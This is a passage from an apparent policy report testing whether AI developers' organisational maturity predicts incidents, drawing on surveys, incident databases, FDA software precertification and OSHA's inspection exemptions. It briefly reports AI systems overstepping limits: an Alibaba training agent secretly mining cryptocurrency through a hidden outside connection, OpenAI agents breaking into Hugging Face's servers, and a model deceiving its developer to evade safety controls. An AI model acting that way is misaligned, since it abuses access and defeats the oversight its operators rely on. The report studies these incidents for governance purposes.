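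That paper also describes what happened after Norway wrote safety culture into its petroleum regulations in 2001. Investigation reports began to attribute widespread rule-breaking to "poor culture", which the paper suggests may have encouraged companies to focus on making staff comply. If so, the rule promoted something closer to obedience than to safety culture. A law that rated AI developers on their culture could have the same effect, with managers demanding that staff follow every procedure because compliance is easier to show an inspector than a willingness to question procedures.

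The rescue also gives a reason not to equate maturity with safety. Wackers and Coeckelbergh credit the crew's imagination with saving the platform. Well-defined procedures might have prevented the blowout, but once it had begun, the crew also needed to improvise well. An appraiser who looked only for documented processes could miss this ability.

Surveys can pick up what staff see in their daily work. Workers know whether managers will delay a job to fix a valve, so it makes sense that their answers are some help in forecasting injuries, leaks and shutdowns over the next few months. They are much less likely to know about a badly planned well operation, or a combination of small faults that has never occurred. An AI developer's engineers would probably notice rushed testing or ignored incident reports, but they could all sincerely praise their company's culture while its newest model had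 a dangerous ability nobody had thought to test for.

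## Does organisational maturity predict AI incidents?

Nobody seems to have tested AI developers the way Morrow and colleagues tested nuclear sites, by scoring each one and then counting what went wrong over the following year. The direct evidence is a few surveys of executives, some databases of reported incidents and a growing list of scandals. The surveys offer weak evidence that mature organisations have fewer incidents. There may be too few frontier developers to settle the question by counting serious incidents.

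### What executives report

McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* draws on responses from more than 750 leaders in 38 countries and rates their organisations' maturity. Of the companies that had already invested in responsible AI, 22% reported fewer AI incidents as a benefit, while 42% reported greater efficiency and lower costs and 34% reported more trust from consumers.

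McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) describes a second survey, which covered about 500 organisations and ran from December 2025 to January 2026. Average maturity had risen from 2.0 to 2.3 on a four-level scale, but the share of organisations reporting incidents had stayed at about 8%.

In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 25% of respondents reported a decrease in incidents, up from 17% a year earlier. This isn't independent evidence, because Stanford's AI Index team ran the survey jointly with McKinsey. The 17% and the 22% probably come from the same answers, since 24% of organisations in the earlier survey had no responsible-AI policies, and 17% of all respondents is 22% of those with policies. Among organisations with policies, the newer figure is about 28%.

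Other answers suggest the opposite. Among organisations that had incidents, the share with three to five of them rose from 30% to 50%, and the share that rated their own response "excellent" fell from 28% to 18%. But only 40 organisations (8% of 500) had incidents, so the rise from 30% to 50% amounts to about eight organisations. Organisations may also have been using more AI than the year before.

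A quarter of respondents reported a decrease in incidents, although the share reporting any incidents was only 8% in both years. This is odd, because an organisation can't have fewer incidents if it had none before. Respondents may also have been thinking of minor faults, or of incidents they believed they had avoided, which nobody can count.

McKinsey probably has the data for a better test, since it rated organisations' maturity and asked the same organisations about incidents. It has published how maturity varies with industry, region, spending and who is in charge of responsible AI, but not with incidents. If it split the 500 organisations into a more mature half and a less mature half, and the less mature half was really twice as likely to have had an incident, it would have about a 60% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. That makes the comparison worth publishing,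 although it would still rely on what executives said.

A survey by the accounting and consulting firm EY (2025) comes closer to relating practices to harm. It anonymously polled 975 senior executives online at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion. According to EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?*, companies with clear responsible-AI principles experienced 30% fewer risks than companies without them. Companies that had lost more than $10 million to AI risks averaged 4.5 out of 10 correct controls in place, compared with 6.4 for those that had lost $1 million or less.

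The difference in controls is in the direction supporters of maturity would expect. Reverse causation is unlikely to explain it, because a company that has just lost $10 million would normally add controls rather than remove them. But the same executives reported both the controls and the losses, and few of them seem to have understood the controls well. When EY asked them to match controls to five AI risks, only 12% of them, and 6% of the chief executives, got all five right.

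EY's results are also about harm to the company. EY includes setbacks to sustainability goals among its "risks", and it counts only the company's own losses. A chatbot that gives a customer dangerous medical advice may cost the company nothing if the customer never complains.

EY found that 99% of companies had lost money because of AI risks, whereas McKinsey found that 8% had experienced an incident. EY surveyed only large companies and asked different questions, but a gap this wide suggests that neither figure is a reliable measure of how often AI causes harm.

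None of these surveys shows that maturity predicts incidents, because each collected data on practices and harm at the same time, often from people responsible for those practices. An executive who has persuaded the board to spend $5 million on responsible AI has an incentive to believe that the money prevented incidents. EY and McKinsey also sell companies advice on AI management, and both conclude that companies should invest more in it. Their figures may still be accurate, but the firms chose which comparisons to publish.

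Most of the respondents' organisations use AI but do not develop frontier models. A bank that buys a chatbot can train its staff to check the answers, but it can't retrain the model or stop a spy from stealing it. Even a well-designed survey of such companies would provide little evidence about whether maturity matters at the companies that build the models.

### What incident databases can show

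The AI Incident Database collects cases in which AI systems allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Its editors review each submission, and many submissions come from journalists. Stanford HAI reports that the database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, and that its coverage leans towards English-language media and highly visible cases. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) instead uses software to search news reports in many languages, and it counted 435 incidents in January 2026 alone.

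The OECD's total is higher even though its definition of an incident is narrower, excluding near misses. The method of collection evidently has a very large effect on the count. A developer that journalists watch closely could easily have more recorded incidents than a more dangerous one they ignore.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) points out that there is no agreed way to count a failure that happens many times. Around the start of 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, according to researchers' estimates cited by the Future of Life Institute. About 23,000 of the images depicted children. A database could count this as one incident or as millions, and how xAI compares with other developers would depend on that choice.

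The databases also don't record how much people use each system, so researchers can't turn the counts into incident rates. It can also be hard to decide which company an incident should be attributed to. A mother sued both Character.AI and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She claimed that a Character.AI chatbot had encouraged him, and that Google was a "co-creator" because it had supplied money, staff and technology. Google replied that Character.AI was a separate company that designed and managed its own models. The parties settled in 2026, and the Future of Life Institute lists the case under Google DeepMind. Attributing it to Character.AI instead would improve Google's record without any new evidence about Google's safety.

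This problem will grow as more companies build products on other companies' models. Sidhu and colleagues note that the signs of an incident may be scattered among the developer, a cloud provider and the businesses that use the model, so no single party sees them all. The developer's maturity might matter a lot for some of these incidents and hardly at all for others.

Some incidents are public only because the developer disclosed them. Without instruction, an AI agent being trained at Alibaba opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and began using the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency. A firewall caught it, and Alibaba's researchers described it in a paper. Another developer could have kept the same incident quiet. As with hospitals, a longer list of reported incidents may reflect more harm or more honest reporting. Sidhu and colleagues add that AI has no widely used system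 for recording near misses, which mature high-risk industries collect routinely.

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) come closest to using these records to study maturity. They started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database and kept 480 from 2020 to 2026, leaving out scams, deliberate misuse and other cases they considered less relevant. They then used software to search the records for evidence of practices that three sets of rules call for, including the monitoring that the EU's AI Act requires after a high-risk system's release.

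Organisations' own monitoring uncovered only 24 of the 480 incidents (5%). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the other 456. Of the 24, 87.5% showed at least partial compliance with the EU's monitoring rule, compared with 5.3% of the 456.

Much of this large apparent advantage for organisations that monitor their systems follows from the method. Mumtaz and colleagues judged compliance with the monitoring rule partly by how the incident was discovered, so internal detection already counted as evidence of monitoring. They also warn that organisations with internal monitoring may be more mature in other ways, and that the database probably misses many incidents that companies find and fix privately.

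The study also found no evidence of the required monitoring in 77% of the incidents. Some of those organisations may have had monitoring that never appeared in the records, since a journalist writing about a harmful chatbot has little reason to describe it. The EU rule also did not yet exist for most of the period.

All 480 cases are incidents, so the study can't show whether monitoring makes incidents rarer. That would also require data on cases where no incident occurred.

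### Incidents at highly rated and poorly rated developers

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index describes incidents at both high-ranked and low-ranked developers. The table shows two developers from the top three and two from the bottom three.

| Developer | Score (A = 4.0) | Incident | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Press reports suggested that US forces may have used its model Claude in targeting a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. The strike killed 175 to 180 people. | Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied involvement. Its chief executive said that he did not know how the military had used the system, but that a human had made the final decision. |
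| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | A father's lawsuit alleges that the Gemini chatbot drove his son to suicide in October 2025. | Google said that Gemini had told the man it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. |
| xAI | 0.65 | Grok mass-produced sexualised images, including images of children. | xAI first blamed users, then restricted image editing on X. Reporters found that the separate Grok app still allowed it. |
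| DeepSeek | 0.47 | In 2025 researchers found more than a million of its records, including users' chats, in a database that anyone could open without a password. | DeepSeek secured the database within about 30 minutes of the researchers' warning, but never replied to them. |

OpenAI, the other developer in the top three, faces lawsuits much like the one against Google. Mistral, which came last, confirmed a security breach in 2026 in which hackers stole source code, but said its core systems and users' data were unaffected.

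Judging by these cases, the failures at the poorly rated developers look more basic. Protecting a database with a password is routine for a mature organisation. DeepSeek didn't have a security contact, so the researchers who found the database had to guess at employees' LinkedIn profiles to warn the company. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, which looks like a serious failure of control at a highly rated developer.

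The alleged harm is also worse at the top of the ranking, where the cases involve deaths. This may have more to do with who uses the models than with how well the companies are run. A developer whose model the US military uses can play a part in disasters that a developer without military customers could not. The cases against Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are allegations or unconfirmed reports, so their models may not have caused the deaths.

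Different cases could support a different conclusion. The index lists incidents at all nine companies, so we cannot tell them apart by whether they have had one.

These scores can't show whether maturity predicts incidents either, because the institute gave them after the incidents and partly because of them. The Winter 2025 edition is a fairer test because it came out before the scandal over Grok's images. It ranked xAI fourth of eight companies and gave it a D, the same grade as Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek. A regulator using those grades would have had reason to worry more about xAI than about Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but not more than about the other companies with a D.

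xAI's own history was arguably a better warning. In July 2025, as Stanford HAI describes, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler shortly after an update that relaxed its safety filters. That is only one company, but it raises the possibility that past incidents would forecast later ones at least as well as a maturity rating would.

### How much data would a fair test need?

Even with perfect incident records, nine developers are very few. Suppose a researcher ranks them by maturity, with 1 as the most mature, and by incident rate, with 1 as the lowest. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the two orders agree. If *d* is the difference between a developer's two ranks and there are *n* developers:

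ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

For nine developers, this simplifies to ρ = 1 − Σ*d*²/120. The correlation is 1 if the two orders match exactly, and averages 0 if they are unrelated. It has to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the squared differences must total at most 36.

A single developer far out of place could exceed that limit. If the two orders matched perfectly except that the most mature developer had the seventh-lowest incident rate, the next six developers would each move up one place. The squared differences would be 36 for the first developer and 1 for each of those six, making 42. The correlation would be 0.65, which is not significant.

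Any real correlation between maturity and incidents is likely to be much weaker than 0.7. Among teams and organisations in other industries, the correlation between safety climate and injuries had a magnitude of 0.34. If the correlation for AI developers were that strong, a study of nine developers would find a significant result only about one time in ten. An 80% chance of finding one would require about 66 developers, far more than there are at the frontier.

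Researchers could also divide developers into a mature group and an immature group and count incidents for longer. Suppose that mature developers have one serious incident every 20 years on average, or 0.05 a year, and immature ones have twice as many, or 0.10 a year. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, each group needs this many developer-years (one developer operating for one year):

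7.85 × (1/0.05 + 1/0.10) / (ln 2)² = 7.85 × 30 / 0.48 ≈ 490

The 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and the 80% chance of detection, and ln 2 is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two rates. The two groups together need about 980 developer-years, which nine developers would take about 109 years to accumulate. This estimate is optimistic because the formula assumes that incidents are independent and that all developers in a group have the same underlying rate.

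So if a study of frontier developers found no significant link between maturity and serious incidents, that would be very weak evidence that maturity doesn't matter. With so little data, we should expect that result even if immature developers were twice as dangerous.

More frequent incidents would take much less time to study. If mature developers had two incidents a year and immature ones had four, the same formula gives about 12 developer-years for each group. Nine developers could provide that much data for both groups in under three years. To find incidents this frequent, researchers would have to count lesser failures, as they count gas leaks on oil platforms, and those failures would have to be related to the disasters people most want to prevent. That assumption can fail badly, as it did at BP, where the injury rate was a poor guide to the risk of disaster.

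### A study that could answer the question

A convincing study would need many more companies than the nine in the index. Researchers could recruit a few hundred that develop AI products for the public, and report results for frontier developers separately. Two teams would independently rate each company's practices without seeing its incident record, and the researchers would finalise the scores before counting harm.

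They would then count incidents for about three years, using one definition of an incident and one rule for repeated failures. New laws could supply some of the data. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the type of harm. California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition.

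These reports would not be enough. Most of the categories require severe harm, so there should be few reports. However, California's definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round safety controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Companies also can't report incidents they don't notice, so a company with poor monitoring might report none.

Researchers could get round this by drawing a random sample of conversations from every developer's logs, much as hospital researchers sample patients' records. People who didn't know the developers' maturity scores would judge which conversations had caused harm or come close to it. If harm occurred in one conversation in 10,000 at mature developers and two in 10,000 at immature ones, researchers would need about 245,000 conversations from each group, by the same formula. That would be manageable if software did the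 initial sorting. The researchers would have to protect users' privacy, which is difficult because people can sometimes be identified even from anonymised data.

Researchers could measure each developer's rate more precisely by reading more conversations, but that would not make up for having too few developers. It also would not reveal a stolen model or an agent that had broken into another company's computers. Researchers would need to count those incidents separately, using security records that companies normally keep secret.

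The study should compare incidents per million conversations, and medical chatbots only with other medical chatbots. The most important comparison for a regulator would be between developers with similar past incidents and product test results. If the more mature developers still caused less harm afterwards, an appraisal would add to what the regulator could already find out. If they didn't, the regulator could save the cost of the appraisal.

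Researchers would need an experiment to find out whether improving a company's maturity reduces harm. They could offer smaller developers free help with their safety practices, choose half of the applicants at random to receive it at once, and make the rest wait three years. If harm fell more during those years among the developers that got help, the help probably caused the difference. There are too few frontier developers for such an experiment, so regulators would still have to judge how far the results from smaller companies applied to OpenAI or Anthropic.

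## Can an assessment of the developer replace review of its medical software?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) seems to have come closer than any other regulator to testing a maturity-based rule for software, in a pilot that ran from 2017 to 2022. The scheme, called precertification, would have given lighter product reviews to medical software developers that showed a strong "culture of quality and organizational excellence". The FDA ended the pilot without introducing the scheme. In 2026 it refused a petition from Harrison.ai, which makes AI for reading medical scans, to let some developers skip review if they had already passed it once. Both times, the FDA decided that it could not learn enough about a product by assessing its developer.

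### The idea behind precertification

US law treats much of the software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device. It sorts devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate risk) and class III (high risk). Before selling a new class II device, a company usually has to send the FDA a "510(k)" notification and wait for the FDA to agree that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

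Congress created this system in 1976. In its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the FDA argued that the system suits software badly, because developers keep changing software after release and can fix faults quickly. Reviewers also have to go over a company's way of working again each time it submits a product, even if little has changed.

Lenz (2022), in *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*, describes the four parts of the plan:

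1. The FDA appraises the developer.
2. It decides whether a particular product needs a review before release.
3. If so, it carries out a shorter review than usual.
4. The developer and the FDA follow how the product performs in real use.

The plan would have given mature developers lighter duties, on the premise that rigorous and consistent development produces safe and effective software. The evidence on the CMM gives that premise some support within a single company, but much less in comparisons between companies, which the FDA would have had to make.

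### What the FDA appraised

The appraisals covered twelve elements, including some that also appear in the CMM, such as requirements management and configuration management, and some closer to safety culture, such as transparency and leadership. FDA staff met quality managers, security engineers, clinical experts, and customer-service and human-resources staff, some in person and some remotely. The in-person appraisals were much more thorough, but the FDA found the remote ones useful too.

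It noticed three levels of maturity among the companies. At the lowest, a company could show that it followed its written processes. At the next, it used measurements from those processes to support the safety of its products. The most mature companies could give specific examples of improvements they had made because of the measurements.

The FDA also gathered about 250 indicators and metrics from the companies, a public workshop, written comments and published research. It sorted them into nine categories: complaints, data quality, defects, device activations and user adherence, regression testing (checking that a change hasn't broken anything), releases, rollbacks to earlier versions, services, and security. The table gives the formulas for four of the metrics. The right-hand column illustrates how a company might improve each figure without making patients any safer.

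| Indicator | Formula | A way to improve the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint rate | Complaints ÷ units sold | Make it harder to complain |
| Critical defect rate | Critical defects ÷ all defects | Record more trivial defects |
| Defect resolution success | (Resolved defects − reopened defects) ÷ resolved defects | Log a returning defect as a new one |
| Issues foreseen | Issues that occurred and that the company had already identified ÷ all issues | List every conceivable issue in advance |

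Even so, these indicators are more informative than a raw count of incidents. The complaint rate adjusts for how many people have the product, and the last formula tests whether a company can foresee problems, which matters a lot for AI. The FDA learned more from indicators of how well processes work over time than from reading the procedures alone, which is a reason not to rate AI developers by their published policies.

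The FDA ended up with hundreds of overlapping indicators, partly because companies used different words and formulas for much the same thing. To compare developers, a regulator would have to choose a few indicators and define them exactly.

### Testing whether an appraisal could stand in for a review

In the first tests, FDA staff took submissions the agency had already reviewed and replaced some of the usual software documents with a summary of an appraisal. They concluded that the summary should be either a short statement that the company was precertified, with no further questions, or a detailed report that reviewers could examine properly. Summaries of medium length raised more questions than they answered, especially for reviewers who had no first-hand experience of the appraisals.

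Lenz points out that the detailed report might take as much work to write as the documents it replaced. If so, precertification would save much effort only when reviewers took the certificate on trust.

In the second, prospective tests, volunteers submitted new products through the De Novo route, which is for novel devices of low or moderate risk. The FDA planned to compare its normal decision on each product with a decision based on a "mock" package of an appraisal and a shorter review. Only the normal decision counted, so the tests put no patients at extra risk.

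Few suitable products came forward. The De Novo route also caused a legal problem, because when the FDA authorises a new type of device this way, it sets conditions that apply to every later device of that type. Conditions written for the pilot would therefore have bound companies outside it. The FDA decided that this was not the best way to test the idea. Its final report gives no count of how often the two kinds of decision agreed.

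### What the pilot found

The FDA found that it could avoid repetition by using information about a company's development process across several of its products. But it could not yet identify even a group of low-risk devices for which appraising the company alone would be enough. It also found that appraisals could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity "for all moderate-risk devices". This wording leaves open whether they could for some. The FDA considered product reviews particularly valuable for novel and higher-risk devices.

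Clinical performance needs its own review because a company can follow an excellent process and still build an algorithm that misses tumours in patients unlike those in its data. It is more surprising that cybersecurity needs separate review, since good security depends heavily on a company's habits. The FDA's explanation was that devices and their technologies vary too much. An app that controls an insulin pump and a program that reads X-rays may need quite different protections, even if the same careful team wrote both.

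The pilot had serious limits. It had only nine participants, because US law requires a separate approval before an agency can ask ten or more organisations for the same information. The FDA could not make participants supply anything beyond what the law already required, and it had trouble turning what they volunteered into repeatable methods. The participants had also joined a programme for companies with a strong culture of quality, so probably few of them were companies that improvise.

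The FDA began the first appraisals without fixed criteria because it wanted to learn which criteria to use. That was a reasonable way to start, but the FDA admitted that the results were less specific than a regulator would need to make decisions. It recommended that any future scheme define the criteria in advance and use specially trained teams.

Most importantly, the pilot did not test whether the appraisals predicted harm to patients. The plan was to compare them with the FDA's own reviews, so an appraisal that missed the same dangers as the reviewers could still have passed. Nine companies would in any case have been too few to test whether appraisals predict harm, as nine AI developers would be.

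Legal obstacles prevented much of the testing, so the pilot is weak evidence against appraisals of developers in general. It is better evidence on whether appraisals can replace performance data on individual products, because FDA staff still wanted that data even though they had designed the scheme, spent years on it and presumably wanted it to work.

The FDA proposed appraising developers at every level of risk and then reviewing individual products less often and more briefly, concentrating on clinical performance, cybersecurity and whatever else an appraisal can't reveal. It said this would need new legislation but, as Lenz notes, gave little detail about what the law should contain.

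### One earlier clearance as proof of competence

In October 2025, Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt four types of radiology software from 510(k) review. Some of these programs mark or assess suspicious areas on a scan, and others move urgent scans to the front of the queue. The company's press release, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*, says the four types account for about 15% of the clearances on the FDA's list of AI devices.

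According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, a company would need at least one earlier clearance to qualify. A clearance for triage software would count only for more triage software, but a clearance for any of the three detection and diagnosis types would count for all three. A company with one clearance for software that marks suspicious areas could therefore have sold, without a new review, software that judges whether those areas are cancer. It would still have had to maintain a quality system, report injuries, train users and monitor the software after release.

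An earlier clearance is a very rough sign of maturity, because it records one good result rather than how the company works, but a regulator can look it up in seconds.

The company mainly argued that slow review also harms patients. Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* describes the petition's claim of an "innovation gap" between the United States and Europe, in which companies leave features out of their American products because each one needs more evidence. Harrison.ai's blog post *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* says that AI helps with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States, and that the country could have 42,000 too few radiologists by 2033. The company has nine US clearances covering 13 uses, but argues that patients would benefit from software that looks for more than 100 findings at once. If a scan taken at night waits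 hours for a radiologist, such software might catch a cancer that nobody was looking for.

This is a serious argument, and a regulator who counts only the harm from bad software will miss it. But it holds only if the software works, which the review is supposed to determine. Harrison.ai also had a commercial interest in a rule that rewarded companies that already had clearances.

Under US law, a petition of this kind succeeds automatically if the FDA does not respond within 180 days. The FDA refused this one on 1 April 2026, about three weeks before the deadline.

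### Why the FDA refused

Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the petition drew more than 45 comments, most of them opposed. Carey quotes the FDA's letter, in which the agency argued that a clearance "may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient in" the processes behind even the cleared device, let alone those that a future device would need. Each use requires different clinical experts, different data and a different way of establishing the right answer. Software that finds suspicious areas must also be tested differently from software that judges whether they are cancer.

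The petition also said that radiologists would notice if a change had made the software worse, since they look at the images themselves. This mattered because one of the FDA's usual grounds for an exemption is that users can easily detect such changes before they cause harm. The FDA replied that it is often unknown at the time whether the software is right. If software marks an area on a mammogram, the doctor may need to do a biopsy to find out whether it is cancer, so a healthy patient may have an unnecessary biopsy before the error is found.

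Harrison.ai wanted companies to judge the risk of their own products and plan their monitoring accordingly. The FDA objected that it would have no way to evaluate those plans.

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) argued that a developer's good record shows engineering ability but does not show that a new product works on patients. It also warned that radiology AI can fail silently, for example by missing a finding, so poor performance may go unnoticed for a long time.

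The American College of Radiology (2026) reported its members' view that one clearance does not show that a company has a mature quality system for all such products. It suggested that the FDA require evidence of maturity before granting any exemptions, perhaps through a readiness assessment or a targeted audit. The College also wanted companies to join an independent national registry of AI performance, such as its own.

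A proper audit would measure maturity better than an earlier clearance does. But RSNA's objection would apply even if the FDA could measure maturity perfectly, because an excellent developer of mammogram software may not know what goes wrong in brain scans.

### What the delayed submissions show

The FDA looked at all the submissions it had cleared over several years for one type of detection or diagnosis software. According to Carey, it had put each one on hold before clearing it, partly because of problems with the performance testing or its results. Many of the companies already had an authorisation for similar software.

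Harrison.ai describes the figures slightly differently. It says they cover all the submissions that companies filed and that performance testing was the reason for most of the holds. In both accounts, the FDA put every submission on hold, including those from experienced companies.

If an earlier clearance reliably indicated competence, some experienced companies should have avoided a hold. Suppose 20 of the submissions came from such companies, and each had a 14% chance of being good enough at the first attempt. The FDA would then have held all 20 only about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). So unless very few of the submissions came from experienced companies, those companies rarely satisfied the reviewers at the first attempt.

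However, a test that everyone fails can't distinguish good developers from bad ones. Experienced companies may have had small gaps in their evidence while newcomers had dangerous products, and both would count as holds. Harrison.ai disagrees with the FDA and concludes that the standard of evidence should be reconsidered. It particularly objects to the expensive studies in which many radiologists read many scans with and without the software, and would prefer to test the software alone in most cases.

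The value of the reviews depends on how the products changed between the hold and the clearance. If companies corrected their algorithms or dropped claims they couldn't support, the reviews protected patients from faults that experience had not prevented. If they only reformatted their results, the delay achieved little. Harrison.ai says that companies sometimes reduce the scope of their products in response to the FDA's comments and that the agency doesn't systematically track this. The FDA could learn a lot by comparing the changes made by experienced companies with those made by newcomers.

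### Approving changes in advance

The FDA suggested that companies could achieve some of what Harrison.ai wanted through predetermined change control plans. In such a plan, a company describes the updates it expects to make to a product, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the product. The company can then make those updates without a new submission for each one.

For example, the plan for software that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays might allow the company to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided the software still found at least 95% of the collapsed lungs in a fixed set of test images. Extending the software to detect lung cancer would be outside the plan and need a new review.

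This relief is tied to the product, so a company with an average record can have it if the plan is sound. Even an outstanding record doesn't exempt a company from review for a new use. The first plans appeared as early as 2020, before Congress had explicitly authorised them, according to a law firm's briefing, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

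Harrison.ai says the plans don't solve its main problem, the evidence that the FDA expects for software with many uses. RSNA likes the plans but says companies use them inconsistently, and wants the FDA to make them compulsory.

These plans don't remove the need for a mature developer either. Someone at the company has to run the agreed test, keep the test images separate from the training data and cancel the update if the result is 94%. The FDA approves the plan but doesn't watch the company follow it. A well-run company is more likely to do these things, so a regulator might reasonably check less well-run companies more often.

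### Scaling the evidence to the risk

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. The paper was not a policy proposal, and the FDA invited comments until 19 October. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes a grid with two axes. One is what the software does, ranging from giving general information, to telling someone what to do, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

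Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting a cream for a poison ivy rash is low on the grid, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high, even though the software only gives advice. For software that acts by itself, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. A company can't lower the risk rating just by adding "talk to your doctor".

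Both axes measure hazard, and neither concerns the developer's maturity.

Companies would first run standard tests on the finished product to check, for example, whether it recognises an emergency, resists manipulation and performs equally well for different groups of patients. They would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. For some products, it might be enough to run the software on old patient records or silently alongside doctors, while others might need a full clinical study. But as Covington notes, the FDA has not said how much evidence each part of the grid would require.

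Many of these products will rely on a general-purpose model from another company, so it is unclear which company a regulator would assess. A hospital-software company could be very mature and still have no control over updates to the model its product uses. The FDA proposes to evaluate the finished device in any case. It also suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models, which device makers could refer to with permission.

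The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release if companies monitored their products more closely afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, strongly favours this. It argues that a pre-release study tests one version on one group of patients, whereas monitoring can catch problems that nobody predicted. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested similar trade-offs for other devices but has been reluctant to make them.

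If patients had to rely on monitoring instead of earlier testing, the developer's maturity would matter more, because the FDA would need to know that the company can detect a fault and will act on it. A company that does little to look for mistakes may appear safer than one that searches hard, as with hospitals' incident reports. An appraisal of the company could help the FDA judge this, though it can't show whether the product works.

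### Maturity appraisals without lighter product review

The FDA already supports a CMMI-based maturity appraisal for device makers. The CMMI Institute describes a pilot, begun in January 2018, in which the FDA used an adapted version of the model to look at manufacturing and changed some of its own regulatory activities. The pilot grew into the Voluntary Improvement Program, run by the Medical Device Innovation Consortium, a public-private partnership. Outside appraisers look at 11 areas of practice and tell the company where it is strong and where it could improve. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the FDA can receive the data with the companies' names removed.

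That arrangement probably makes companies more honest with the appraisers, but it prevents the FDA from using the shared data to decide which companies to trust. The programme doesn't replace FDA inspections, according to RAPS's *FDA's final guidance clarifies participation in medical device Voluntary Improvement Program*.

An FDA official told a conference in 2025 that the approach had "a lot of win-wins" and led to better, safer products. The consortium has also tried it with manufacturers that had known compliance problems. According to Citeline's *MDIC's ASC Pilot Shows Continuous Improvement Approach May Work For More Manufacturers*, participants found that it improved attitudes and their relationship with the FDA, and ended enforcement actions.

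These are the opinions of people involved in the programme, and a better relationship with the regulator does not show that fewer patients were injured. Comparing participants' safety records with those of other manufacturers would not show whether the programme reduces injuries either. RAPS reports that a company needs a positive inspection history to join the main programme, so participants would probably have had better safety records even without an appraisal.

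## What happened when regulators inspected well-rated workplaces less?

The FDA never put precertification into effect, but other US regulators have treated highly rated organisations more lightly for years. Since 1982 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has exempted workplaces with excellent safety systems from routine inspections. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran a similar scheme from 2000 to 2009. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead inspects every nuclear power plant and adds inspections where it finds problems.

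Auditors found that workplaces in OSHA's scheme often kept their status after deaths, serious violations or years of high injury rates. But nobody seems to have shown whether inspecting them less made them more dangerous.

### How a workplace avoids routine inspections

OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) exempt approved workplaces from inspections that OSHA schedules in advance. These workplaces must still obey the same safety law as any other, and OSHA still inspects them after a death, a serious accident or a worker's complaint.

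The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the process in GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009):

1. The workplace applies. It must have had a safety management system for at least a year, no open enforcement action and no wilful violations in the past three years. Its injury rate must be below its industry's average for at least one of the three most recent years.
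2. Three to five OSHA staff visit for about four days. They interview workers and managers, check the injury records and walk round the site. Trained volunteers from other approved workplaces sometimes help.
3. OSHA admits the site as "Star", for exemplary systems, or "Merit", for good systems that need some improvement.
4. The site evaluates itself every year and sends OSHA its injury figures. OSHA returns to a Star site every three to five years.

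This is close to a maturity appraisal. OSHA's *Voluntary Protection Programs Policies and Procedures Manual* (2026) now requires seven elements, including management leadership, worker participation and a way of finding hazards. Unlike the CMM, the scheme also requires a good safety record.

OSHA may not visit approved sites any less than other workplaces. It is responsible for about 8.6 million worksites, so an ordinary workplace can go many years without a routine inspection, while a Star site should get a four-day visit at least every five years. But the visits are more lenient than inspections, because a site has up to 90 days to correct any hazard the team finds, provided it protects its workers in the meantime.

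### Sites that kept their status

GAO looked at every federally managed VPP site where OSHA knew of a death between January 2003 and August 2008. There were 30 such sites, with 32 deaths. OSHA's regional offices were supposed to decide after each death whether the site should stay in the scheme, but their VPP files contained no record of what they had done. GAO had to reconstruct it from interviews and inspection files:

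| What happened after the deaths | Sites |
|---|---|
| Stayed in until the next scheduled review | 17 |
| Went on one-year conditional status | 5 |
| Withdrew | 5 |
| Still awaiting the end of OSHA's investigation | 3 |

One of the 17 had three fatal accidents. Another kept its Star status after OSHA cited it for ten violations related to a death. Seven of the violations were serious, and one concerned discrepancies in its injury logs.

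Seven serious violations are good evidence that something was wrong with the workplace's safety system, even though a death doesn't prove it. OSHA had collected that evidence itself. Its appraisal of the workplace was now out of date, but nobody had to record why they still trusted it.

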